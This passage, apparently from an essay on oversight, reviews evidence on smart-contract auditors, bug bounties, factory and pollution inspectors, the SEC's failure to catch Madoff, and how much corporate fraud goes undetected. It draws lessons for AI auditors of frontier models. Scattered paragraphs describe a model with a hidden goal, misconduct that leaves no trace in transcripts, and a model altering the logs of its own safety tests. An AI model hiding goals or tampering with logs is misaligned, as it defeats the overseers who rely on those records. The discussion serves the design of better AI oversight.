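A top-tier audit firm loses about four percentage points of market share, or a fifth of its typical share, within three months of a breach at a client. After six months the loss is no longer statistically significant. Clients choose and pay the auditor, and they seem to forget breaches fairly quickly.

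### Paying anyone who finds a flaw

Many projects also offer bounties, which are rewards for anyone who reports a security flaw, with larger rewards for more serious flaws. An audit firm usually works before launch, gets the same fee whatever it finds, and then stops. Bounty hunters can keep examining the live program for as long as the offer lasts, and are paid only if they find a flaw. Firms carry out 91% of the audits before launch, and bounty hunters carry out 77% of those afterwards.

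Bug bounties bring in many people with different skills, who are less likely to all miss the same flaw than a small team that follows one method. The project also does not need to know in advance who is good at finding flaws, because it pays for results. But someone has to check every report, including the false ones.

Landsman and colleagues found that projects with bounties were 0.4 percentage points less likely to have a breach in the following period than similar projects without bounties. When they compared each project's periods with and without a bounty, the difference was 1.7 points.

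Comparing the same project with and without a bounty may make bounties look better than they are. Breaches are most common soon after launch, so a project that adds a bounty later would probably become safer anyway, and the listed controls do not include a project's age. Projects are also much more likely to start a bounty after a breach. The period without a bounty then includes the breach that prompted the bounty, so even a useless bounty would seem to have made the project safer.

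Landsman and colleagues again used the release of ChatGPT to deal with selection. They estimate that a bounty lowers the chance of a breach within six months by 28 percentage points. That can't be right for a typical project, since only 4% suffer a breach in their first six months, when the danger is greatest. Bounties may well reduce breaches, but we can't tell from these estimates by how much.

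Developers could offer similar rewards to people or AI systems that find misbehaviour in a frontier model, much as the optimists Cotra describes hope to reward models for exposing one another. But developers could reward only findings that someone can confirm, and a hidden goal would be hard to confirm.

### Problems outside the auditor's scope

Code auditors cannot prevent a theft that does not depend on the code. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 published findings from 22 audit firms with 218 incidents that cost about $7.76 billion in total between January 2022 and March 2026. The table shows some of the main types of problem. "Keys" in the table are the secret codes that authorise payments.

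| Type of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program's logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Poor code quality | 13.0% | Not listed as a cause |
| Unchecked input | 10.0% | Not listed as a cause |
| Faulty control of who may do what | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Manipulated prices | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Stolen keys | Negligible | 24.4% |
| Deception of people | Negligible | 19.5% |

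Stolen keys and deception account for 43.9% of the losses. Beyer attributes 49.6% to attacks that work through people, a category that also includes attacks through outside suppliers and through votes on how to run a project. These attacks made up 69 of the 218 incidents.

A few very large thefts strongly affect these shares. In 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by deceiving its staff, which accounts for 18% of all losses. Without that theft, the 49.6% share would fall to about 38%. But the total seems to leave out a $624 million theft from Ronin Network in 2022, which Beyer elsewhere attributes to stolen keys. Including both thefts would raise the share to about 58%.

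The mismatch between findings and losses could arise even if auditors look for the right things. If auditors report logic errors and developers fix them before launch, logic errors should cause few losses. The mismatch could also arise if auditors spent their time on trivial flaws that no thief would use, and about 60% of the findings are low severity or purely informational. Beyer's data can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows what would have happened to the same projects without an audit.

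Beyer cites an earlier study of 23,327 smart contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of them. Some of the flags were presumably false alarms, and many of the contracts held too little money to be worth attacking. The number of problems an auditor reports is therefore a poor measure of how much harm the audit prevents.

Of the 218 incidents, 105 (48%) hit projects that had received at least one public audit. In the data collected by Landsman and colleagues, 46% of projects had an audit before launch. The similarity of these percentages is not good evidence that audits don't work, because the two groups are not comparable. Beyer's incidents include exchanges and other businesses, and thieves prefer targets with a lot of money, which also tend to buy audits.

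### Missing a fault and never being asked to look

Beyer, who works for the security firm Oak Security, concludes that audits are effective within their narrow scope. A conventional audit covers the source code of one version of a program, but usually not how staff store keys and approve payments, or which outside software the project depends on. Customers who hear that a project passed an audit may assume the audit covered all of this.

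An auditor who reads the flawed code and misses the problem may need more skill, more time, or a colleague who notices different things. An auditor whose client never asked about key storage needs access to the missing evidence and the job of examining it. More skill, more time, or more reviewers of the same code would not help. Between these two cases are the reviewers who had the flawed code in front of them but did not think of security as their job, many of whom only needed to be told to check for security problems.

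The distinction also affects how we should interpret the results from Landsman and colleagues. The breaches they studied include the theft from Orbit Bridge, which Beyer attributes to a stolen key. Such thefts make code audits look less effective, even though a perfect audit of the code would not have prevented them. If half of all losses come from outside the code, perfect code audits could prevent at most the other half.

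But "out of scope" is also a convenient excuse. Beyer counts nine of the 12 largest incidents at audited projects as outside the normal scope of an audit. The number appears to be eight, because he attributes one of the nine to a type of code flaw that auditors routinely report. In the other three incidents, he says, the vulnerable code was newer than the audit, explicitly excluded from it, or on a path that the auditors had not fully examined. The last of these is an ordinary miss if the code was within the scope.

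The developers of a restricted assistant would have to decide what it may see. If they give it only transcripts of a frontier model's conversations, it can't find misconduct that leaves no trace in them. The assistant might do very well at detecting faults planted in transcripts, but that test would not reveal this gap. Developers would also need to plant faults in places the assistant does not normally examine, such as the training data or records of the model's tool use. They would have to repeat the audit after retraining the model or giving it new tools, since the earlier audit would not cover those changes.

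## Factory and pollution inspectors

When a smart-contract auditor misses a flaw, we usually can't tell whether the auditor lacked the skill to find it or had too little reason to look. The client chooses the auditor and pays the same fee whatever the audit finds. Many factory inspectors work on similar terms, and records of their visits show how their reports vary with their training, their familiarity with the factory and who pays them. In one experiment in India, researchers changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid, then remeasured the pollution to check the auditors' reports.

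### Checking working conditions

Brands that sell clothes, toys or electronics often buy them from factories they do not own. Many hire auditors to check these factories for child labour, excessive hours, illegally low pay, blocked fire exits and other breaches of the brands' rules. The auditors can miss serious problems. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) gives the example of a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard. Within weeks, a fire there killed hundreds of workers. Locked emergency exits and barred windows had trapped some of them.

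To find out what affects auditors' reports, Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company did all of them between 2004 and 2009, and about 70% were in China. The average audit reported 6.5 violations.

The researchers compared audits of the same factory with one another, because some auditors may get worse factories than others. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors and the number of previous audits at the factory. The company told them that it assigned auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not send its strictest auditors whenever a factory was getting worse.

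| Feature of the audit | Violations reported | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor had visited the factory before | 4% fewer | Yes |
| Longest-serving auditor had six years at the company, not two | 9% more | Yes |
| Best-trained auditor had taken one more auditing course | 2% more | Yes |
| An auditor had a graduate degree | 3% more | No |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more | Yes |
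| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more | Yes |
| Factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8% fewer | Yes |

None of these differences is large. The two biggest, for experience and for who paid, are each about half a violation per audit. The benefit of experience levelled off after about six years. The courses covered skills such as interpreting labour law and spotting manipulated payrolls, and it took about seven extra courses to add one violation to the average report.

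The estimate for education is imprecise because only 13% of teams had a member with a graduate degree. The true difference for these teams could be anywhere from 2% fewer violations to 8% more, so the data do not show that a graduate degree makes no difference. They do support the claim that specific training in auditing is associated with more reported violations.

The results for familiarity and training are also less secure than they appear in the table. When Short and colleagues left out each factory's first audit, or looked only at audit teams of two or more, a returning auditor was associated with about 3% fewer violations and an extra training course with about 1% more, but none of these estimates was statistically significant. The results for experience and for who paid for the audit held up in both checks.

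It is a little surprising that payment mattered even this much, because the brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that pays but can't pick its auditor has limited influence. But the same company did every audit in the data, so the comparison would not reveal whether it went easy on everyone.

### More violations reported, or more violations found

Short and colleagues counted the violations that auditors reported, but nobody knows the true number. If a factory breaks *V* of the *N* rules on a checklist, an auditor with detection rate *d* and false alarm rate *f* will report *dV* + *f*(*N* − *V*) violations on average. A rise in either rate can therefore make the report longer.

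Suppose a factory breaks 10 of 50 rules. An auditor who detects 60% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other 40 rules will report an average of 6.4 violations. That average would rise to 6.9 if the detection rate improved to 65% or if the false alarm rate worsened to 2.25%.

Auditors with more training and experience probably report more violations because they are better at detecting them. Managers at auditing firms told the researchers that experienced auditors learn tricks, such as how to tell that a factory employs children who are absent on the day of the audit. The shorter reports from returning auditors are harder to interpret. These auditors may be lenient with managers they know, or keep looking in the same places. But they may have learned which apparent violations are harmless, or the factory may have fixed exactly the things they look for.

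The same problem affects the factories' apparent progress. The average number of violations reported fell from 9.1 at a factory's first audit to 5.4 at its third and 4.4 at its sixth or later. Factories may have become safer or learned what to hide. There is some evidence of hiding, because in audits after a factory's first, surprise visits found about 8% more violations than announced ones, though they did not find significantly more overall.

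Inspections of American drug plants show even more clearly why a count of findings is a poor measure of skill. *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, an early draft of work that Macher, Mayo and Nickerson published in 2011, analysed 14,162 inspections by 783 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) investigators. It looked at whether each inspection led to the most serious of three verdicts, which calls for official action.

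Investigators who had taken a course on sterilisation were more likely to reach this verdict, but those who had taken a course on making active drug ingredients were less likely to, by an estimated 33 percentage points. The second course may have taught them to recognise that some practices that look worrying are safe, or to see things as the manufacturers do. We can't tell which from the number of serious verdicts.

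Recent practice mattered too. An investigator with ten inspections in the previous year was about 20 percentage points more likely to reach the serious verdict than one with five. Inspections in the year before that one did not have the same effect, and Macher and colleagues suggest that investigators may forget what they have learned. The result might also arise because the FDA gives more work to investigators who deal with troublesome plants, though the researchers adjusted for many features of the plants.

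### Comparing inspections with later recalls

A better test of inspectors is whether their findings predict later problems. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017) compares seven years of inspections of medical-device plants with later recalls. On the whole, plants that did worse in inspections were more likely to have recalls. But as the same investigator returned to a plant, the inspection results became an unreliable guide to recalls.

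The risk of a recall was also 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant than after the first, and 57% higher after the third, whatever the inspection had found. The 57% figure is based on much less data, since the study's appendix lists 3,197 first visits and 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

This makes the innocent explanations for returning inspectors' shorter reports less convincing. If inspectors who know a plant merely stopped raising false alarms, their verdicts should become more informative, and recalls should not increase. The plants do not choose or pay these inspectors, so familiarity seems to be a problem even without a financial conflict of interest.

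The FDA may still tend to send the same investigator back to plants that are already in trouble, which would produce more recalls after repeat visits even if the investigator was as alert as ever. That would not so easily explain why the inspection results became less informative. The researchers recommend rotating investigators, as do Short and colleagues, although several managers at auditing firms told Short's team that an auditor who already knows a factory can finish the job faster.

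Developers could easily rotate AI auditors by starting each audit with a copy that has no memory of previous audits. This would prevent a copy from getting used to a particular frontier model. But copies of the same assistant would probably check the same things, so developers would need to vary the instructions or the underlying model for a new auditor to notice different problems.

### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluter

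The Indian state of Gujarat has required environmental audits of its more polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can fine a plant, close it or have its electricity cut off.

Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, though the written rules for auditors were strict. Each team needed four people with degrees in relevant sciences or engineering, and had to renew its certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for an inaccurate report.

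*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found signs that many auditors were not doing the work at all. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors could charge so little only if they skipped some measurements.

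To check the reports, the researchers sent staff from independent engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and other particles in chimney gas, while the colleges found that 59% did. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, at between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings.

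Plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the colleges were, so some may have run cleaner on audit days. That can't explain most of the difference between the auditors' reports and the colleges' measurements, because plants in the reformed system had the same notice of audits, and their auditors' reports were much closer to what the colleges measured.

### Changing who chooses, pays and checks

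With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tested a different system on 473 plants over two years. They put about half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- The engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning.
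- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also measured pollution at a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The table compares the two systems across all the pollutants, using figures derived from the published estimates.

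| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings over the limit, according to the colleges | 44% | 39% |
| Readings over the limit, according to the auditors | 16% | 33% |
| Excess reports of compliance, in percentage points | 29 | 5 |

Auditors in the ordinary system reported about a third as many readings over the limit as the colleges found, while those in the reformed system reported about 86% as many. These figures only approximate detection rates, because auditors and colleges did not always agree about which readings were too high, and pollution changes from day to day. They are still much better evidence than a count of violations, because the colleges measured the same thing soon after the auditors. The false reports of compliance that remained after the reform were about water pollution. Auditors no longer reported more compliance for air pollution than the colleges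 found.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system. For one common measure of water pollution, a change of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, more than the legal limit of 30. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and it falls by almost half if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped.

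Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Slightly dirty plants had little to fear from an honest report, since an accurate auditor can change behaviour only if somebody acts on the findings.

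### Why the same auditors became more truthful

The reformed system seems to have done more than attract better auditors, because the same firms reported more pollution when the plant was not their customer. Nine firms worked under both systems at the same time in the first year, and 15 did in the second. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system.

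This comparison uses the auditors' reported readings without checking each one. When the researchers compared each firm with itself using only readings the colleges had checked, the improvement was smaller and no longer statistically significant, probably because there were far fewer readings. Still, the plants in the reformed system were, if anything, cleaner, so dirtier plants are unlikely to explain the higher readings.

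Under the ordinary system, an honest auditor risked losing the customer to a more lenient one. Measuring pollution also cost more than most plants would pay. Random assignment stopped plants from replacing strict auditors, and the higher fee covered the cost of the work. Re-measurement made it likely that someone would notice invented numbers.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the reformed system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depended on the others. With a higher fee alone, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. With re-measurement alone, they would still have wanted a reputation for leniency. Random assignment alone would not have helped if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements.

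There is some evidence about the separate parts of the reform. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. At plants under the ordinary system, audit firms became more accurate after the colleges re-measured pollution at one of their clients, presumably because the firms realised it could happen again. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

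Checking only a fifth of the readings can still catch an auditor who cheats regularly. If an auditor invents results for ten plants, and each plant has an independent 20% chance of being measured again, there is about an 89% chance that at least one false result will be checked. A single false report would go unchecked 80% of the time.

The differences Short and colleagues found for training and experience look small compared with this. The two studies measure different things, so we can't conclude that incentives generally matter more than skill. In Gujarat, the auditors already knew how to measure pollution, so most of the inaccuracy could be corrected without more training. Better incentives would have helped much less if the auditors had already been trying hard and failing.

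Developers can copy much of the Gujarat reform. They could reward a restricted assistant for accuracy on cases where they know the answer, and have someone recheck a random sample of its other verdicts. The plants also shopped for lenient auditors, and developers should prevent a version of this. A company eager to release a frontier model could try several AI auditors and publish the most favourable report, even if every auditor was honest. An outside body could prevent this by choosing the auditor before anyone sees the results.

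The recheck is the hardest part to copy. The engineering colleges could find out how dirty the water was by measuring it with the same instruments and methods as the auditors. People could similarly rerun a frontier model's experiment to check whether the assistant was right to approve the results. But if they can't establish the right answer themselves, such as whether the model has a hidden goal, rewarding the assistant for agreeing with them could teach it to repeat their mistakes.

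## Financial examiners, Madoff and undetected fraud

The engineering colleges in Gujarat could expose false pollution reports because they took their own measurements. Financial examiners often have an easier way to check a firm. A genuine trade leaves records with the other party to it, and usually with a central body that recorded the transfer of shares, so an examiner who doubts the trade can ask them.

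The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, had several chances to ask about Bernard Madoff's trades. Madoff told investors he was trading shares and options with their money, and he reported steady profits year after year. The trades were fictitious, and he was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with money from later ones. The SEC did not find the multibillion-dollar fraud before Madoff confessed in December 2008.

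In *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC's Inspector General told a Senate committee how the agency had missed Madoff's fraud. His staff had searched about 3.7 million emails and interviewed 122 people.

### Six complaints

The SEC received six substantive complaints about Madoff's investment business between June 1992 and December 2008. Some offered few details to investigate. In 2005, for example, an anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million wrote that Madoff's company was very secretive and might be running a huge scheme. Other complaints gave reasons that the SEC could check. In 2003, a hedge fund manager pointed out that nobody else using the strategy Madoff described could reproduce his returns.

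In April 2004, SEC examiners found, in the internal emails of another investment firm, one of the clearest arguments that Madoff was misrepresenting his trading. The firm had money with Madoff, and its employees had used public information to check his claims about trading options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. If he was trading on an exchange, he was claiming more trades than the exchange's volume allowed. If he was trading privately, somebody had to take the other side, and the employees could not conceive of anyone who would.

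The SEC received three versions of the most detailed complaint, in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs and called a Ponzi scheme "highly likely".

### Five chances to ask someone else

The SEC ran three examinations and two investigations, including one of each in 1992. Examiners from Washington looked at Madoff's firm in 2004, and examiners from New York in 2005. Enforcement staff opened an investigation in 2006. The outside experts Kotz hired said the most critical step in such a case is to verify the trades with an independent third party. Five times, the staff came close to doing this.

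| Inquiry | Independent evidence | What the staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 examination | Records of the central depository for shares | Got them from Madoff, not from the depository |
| 2004 examination | Trade data from the securities dealers' association | Drafted a request and never sent it |
| 2005 examination | Records of an institution that Madoff said cleared his trades | Asked, learned that there had been no activity, and did not follow up |
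| 2006 investigation | The dealers' association's information on Madoff's options | Asked, learned that he held none on the date in question, and did not follow up |
| 2006 investigation | Documents from European firms on the other side of Madoff's trades | Drafted a letter and decided not to send it |

In 1992 the SEC suspected that an associate of Madoff's was running a Ponzi scheme. It made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but did not investigate Madoff, who had made all the investment decisions. The staff seem not to have considered that Madoff might have repaid these customers with other clients' money, as Ponzi schemes normally do. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that the SEC would have exposed Madoff that year if it had obtained records directly from the depository.

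The Washington examiners said they never sent their request because the data would have taken too long to review. In New York, an assistant director received the reply about Madoff's trades and saw no need to pursue it. The examiners on the case testified that they never saw the reply.

### Why Madoff's own answers were useless

Both teams of examiners caught Madoff in contradictions and found that his little-known investment business was making much more money than his famous share-dealing business. They either ignored the contradictions or asked him to explain them, and accepted even implausible explanations. The enforcement staff later did much the same.

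An answer helps an examiner only if an honest person and a fraudster would answer differently. Madoff would have said his trades were real whether or not they were, and he could make the documents he supplied match his claim. A reply from the institution that supposedly cleared his trades was better evidence because he did not write it.

Suppose an examiner initially sees a 5% chance that a suspect's trades are fictitious. Reassurance from the suspect leaves that at about 5%, since honest people and competent liars both offer it. Now suppose the clearing institution reports no activity. This is almost certain if the trades are fictitious. If they are real, it might happen 2% of the time, perhaps because the examiner asked about the wrong account. The chance of fraud rises to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02), or about 72%, which isn't proof but is a good reason to ask another question.

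The examiners put themselves in the position of a judge in a consultancy by relying on Madoff for evidence they could have gotten from someone else.

### How much skill the check needed

Examiners could have written to a depository to ask whether it had a record of a trade, and they would not have needed to understand options to read a reply that there was no activity. On this view, the SEC's failure had little to do with the gap in expertise between Madoff and its examiners.

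But the staff's lack of skill also mattered. Kotz described the examination teams and the enforcement staff as relatively inexperienced. The enforcement staff did not recognize how strong the complaint listing 30 warning signs was, doubted it almost immediately, and turned down the complainant's offers of more evidence. They spent most of the investigation on whether Madoff should register as an investment adviser and whether his investors had made adequate disclosures.

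A follow-up report, the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), adds that the examiners did not understand how Madoff's firm carried out and settled its supposed trades. Settlement is when money and shares change hands. An examiner who doesn't know which institutions take part won't know whom to ask about a trade, or how strange it is if those institutions have no record of it.

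The two examination teams also concentrated on a different offence, front-running, in which a dealer who knows that a large order is coming trades for himself first. Front-running requires real trades, so the examiners had assumed that Madoff's trades were real, which they needed to check.

The check was therefore easy to carry out, but examiners needed some knowledge to see that it was the one that mattered. Someone with that knowledge can write a rule requiring the check, and examiners who lack the knowledge can follow it. The SEC Office of Inspector General recommended that examiners always verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party, and the examiners' office accepted this and 36 other recommendations. Such a rule would also have helped with obstacles unrelated to skill, such as one team's belief that it might be legally liable if it contacted the funds that had invested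 with Madoff.

The outside experts tested this by repeating parts of the examinations with data the SEC could have obtained. They took one fund's account statements for several days in March 2005 and compared the trades listed there with the trades that Madoff's firm had officially settled. They concluded that this comparison would have given the examiners a serious warning, and that further inquiry would then probably have exposed the Ponzi scheme or at least the fictitious trades. Kotz was a little less cautious in his testimony, where he said that a proper examination would have uncovered the fraud.

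### Five inquiries with the same blind spot

All five SEC inquiries relied on Madoff's own account of his trading, so each new one added little. Working separately did not help the Washington and New York teams, because both made the same mistake. They did not know about each other until Madoff told one team that the other already had the information it wanted.

Kotz found no evidence that anyone who worked on the inquiries had a financial or other improper connection with Madoff that influenced the work. The SEC's staff missed the fraud even though, unlike the pollution auditors in Gujarat, they apparently had no reason to go easy on the firm.

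Many private firms looked at the same warning signs and decided not to invest, even though they had no power to demand documents. This suggests people with ordinary professional knowledge could see that something was wrong. But the firms had an easier decision than the regulator, because an investor can decline to invest on suspicion alone and lose very little if the suspicion is mistaken, while a regulator needs evidence before it can accuse anyone.

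The investigators also judged the complaints knowing that Madoff had committed fraud. The testimony does not include the number of equally alarming complaints the SEC received about honest firms, so we can't tell how many false alarms it would have raised by taking all such complaints seriously. This objection applies less to checking trades with a third party, since an honest firm would usually pass.

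The failed inquiries also helped Madoff attract investors. When potential investors hesitated, he told them that the SEC had examined his firm. Some people invested because the SEC had found no fraud, although nobody there had properly checked whether he was trading.

An AI auditor could follow the same rule about evidence. If a frontier model reports that it ran a safety test, even a weak auditor can check whether there is a log on the computer that should have run it. If the model helped write the logging software, it is harder to guarantee that the model can't alter the log.

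### How much fraud stays hidden

We can't use Madoff's case to estimate how often overseers fail, because it is famous for how badly they failed. That requires a way to count frauds that nobody found. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen to do this.

Andersen audited about a fifth of large American companies, including the energy company Enron, whose accounting scandal broke in late 2001. All of Andersen's other clients came under suspicion. They had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to look for anything Andersen had missed, and journalists and investors were looking for similar scandals. Companies with other auditors got much less attention.

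Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred this misconduct because it had already begun.

Suppose a share *F* of companies are committing fraud, and a share *c* of those frauds normally come to light. Among ordinary companies, the share with a revealed fraud is *cF*. If intense scrutiny exposed every fraud among Andersen's clients, the share with a revealed fraud in that group is *F*. Dividing the first share by the second gives *c* without needing to know *F* in advance.

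For example, 51 of the 353 Andersen clients (14.4%) had to correct their published accounts for something more serious than a clerical error, compared with 117 of the 2,404 other companies (4.9%). The ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.34, which implies that about a third of such misreporting normally comes to light. The table gives all four of the paper's measures, with counts derived from the paper's published totals and ratios.

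| What came to light | Andersen clients | Other companies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that an auditor helped to expose | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 0.29 |
| Corrected accounts, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 0.34 |
| Fraud alleged in shareholders' lawsuits | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 0.47 |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 0.52 |

New auditors are well placed to find bad accounting, but less likely to find, say, a secret agreement to fix prices. Dyck and colleagues therefore base their best estimate of 33% (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%) on the top two rows.

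### Why a third is probably too high

To calculate the normal detection rate, Dyck and colleagues assume that fraud was as common among Andersen's clients as elsewhere and that all of those clients' fraud surfaced. If fraud was instead *k* times as common among them and only a share *s* of it surfaced, the normal detection rate is the ratio multiplied by both *k* and *s*.

The value of *s* can't exceed 1 and is probably lower, since even determined auditors miss things. If 80% of the fraud at Andersen's clients surfaced, the normal detection rate would be about 27%. Enron may also have made people look harder at every company, which would have made the other companies' frauds easier to find than usual. Both problems make the estimate too high, so the paper treats a third as an upper limit on detection.

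This holds only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. If fraud was one and a half times as common among them, the detection rate would be 50% instead of 33%. Andersen became notorious for bad auditing, so it is natural to worry that its clients committed more fraud. Comparing known frauds from before the collapse can't fully settle this, because a lax auditor's clients might have had more undetected fraud.

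Better evidence comes from statistical scores that look for suspicious patterns in a company's accounts, since these do not depend on anyone having caught the company. Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on these scores for 1998 to 2000, and slightly better on some. A somewhat larger share of Andersen's clients had their accounts corrected (16.4% against 13.7%), but the difference was not statistically significant. If it were real, the estimate from corrected accounts would rise from 34% to about 40%.

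From 2004 to 2006, the two groups had similar rates of revealed misconduct. If the earlier scrutiny had only brought forward discoveries that would have happened anyway, the other companies should have had a higher rate in those years as they caught up. The ratio of the two groups' rates was 1.12 for corrected accounts and 0.98 for SEC cases. It was 0.63 for lawsuits, but with so few cases that this does not differ significantly from 1.

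The figure for frauds that auditors exposed is fragile because it compares seven cases with 14. If we leave out communication and transport companies, it doubles from 0.29 to 0.59 and is no longer statistically significant. The figure for corrected accounts barely changes, to 0.36. So the estimate of a third rests mostly on corrected accounts, which do not always involve fraud. Even in the lawsuits, the companies almost always settled before a verdict, so no court established that anyone meant to deceive. The estimate is best read as a detection rate for serious misreporting, some of it deliberate and some of it careless.

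In an average year, about 3.4% of large companies were committing a securities fraud that was later exposed. If the 33% detection rate also applies to securities fraud, about 10% of large companies were committing one at any time (3.4% divided by 0.33). Other methods give even lower detection rates. Dyck and colleagues cite a model of how chief executives manipulate accounts, which estimates that only 6% of a broader kind of manipulation is detected.

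### Who exposes corporate fraud

The one-third estimate covers everyone who might expose a fraud, taken together. In the earlier *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find whoever first brought it to light, who was not always the person who became famous for it. For example, they credit the exposure of Enron to the Texas edition of *The Wall Street Journal* rather than to Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower.

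In 64 cases the company's own management or board revealed the problem, usually after a change of managers or a financial crisis. The table shows who exposed most of the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
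| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |

The two groups with an official duty to look for this kind of fraud, auditors and the SEC, together exposed fewer than one in five. Auditors exposed about 16 of the 216 frauds, or 7%. If only a third of all frauds come to light, auditors exposed 2% or 3% of the total. That estimate is very rough because it combines two studies that define fraud differently. It also leaves out frauds that auditors prevented and false accounts they made a company correct before publication.

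Dyck and colleagues think access to information explains part of the pattern. Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud during their normal work, while the SEC has to search for it in a mass of mostly irrelevant information. An employee who sees a false invoice does not need to know more about finance than the executive who ordered it. Much of the SEC's difficulty is a lack of information, which a tip from an employee can provide.

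Financial rewards also seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues adjusted for features of the industries, but it may exist because staff notice false medical bills more easily than false accounts.

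Without such a reward, speaking up does people more harm than good. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% said that they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were also more likely to lose the client than auditors who stayed quiet. This is a weaker version of the incentive that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat.

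Auditors' share of the cases rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, when a new auditing standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. Apparently, many auditors could have found more fraud before then. Some of the increase was probably temporary, because those years include the search through the accounts of Andersen's former clients.

### Tips about theft at work

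Tips are even more important when employees steal from or cheat their employer. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, covers 2,402 cases that the association's members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips revealed 43% of the frauds, nearly three times as many as internal audit (15%). Managers' reviews found another 13%, and external auditors found no more than about 3%. Employees sent 55% of the tips, and customers and suppliers sent most of the rest.

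External auditors look worse here than they should, because their job is to check whether a company's accounts are accurate overall. The median loss in these cases was $104,000, too little to noticeably affect a large company's accounts, and only 6% of the cases involved false financial statements. The frauds that external auditors found were typically larger than those found through tips.

The collection is also limited to detected frauds, so its figures show how those frauds came to light, not what share of all frauds each method finds. A scheme that cheats many customers gives many people a reason to complain, whereas a careful thief who works alone may leave nobody to send a tip. If most undetected frauds are of the second kind, tips expose a much smaller share of all fraud than 43%.

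The data on warning signs have the same limitation. The ACFE reports that 84% of the fraudsters had shown at least one behavioural warning sign, such as an unusually close relationship with a supplier. But the data include no honest employees, many of whom are also friendly with suppliers. An overseer who investigated everyone with a warning sign might catch most fraudsters, but nearly all the people investigated might be honest.

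Organisations with a hotline or another formal way to report fraud had a median loss of $100,000, compared with $150,000 for those without, and detected frauds after 11 months instead of 17. Well-run organisations are more likely to have hotlines and also to catch fraud in other ways, so the hotlines may explain only part of the difference.

A tip makes an overseer's job easier because the overseer can check one claim instead of searching through everything. This should help a weak overseer, although a frontier model has no human colleagues who might report it. But someone still has to check the claim. The SEC received six complaints about Madoff, one listing about 30 reasons for suspicion, and its staff went to Madoff himself for answers.

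## Volkswagen's emissions tests

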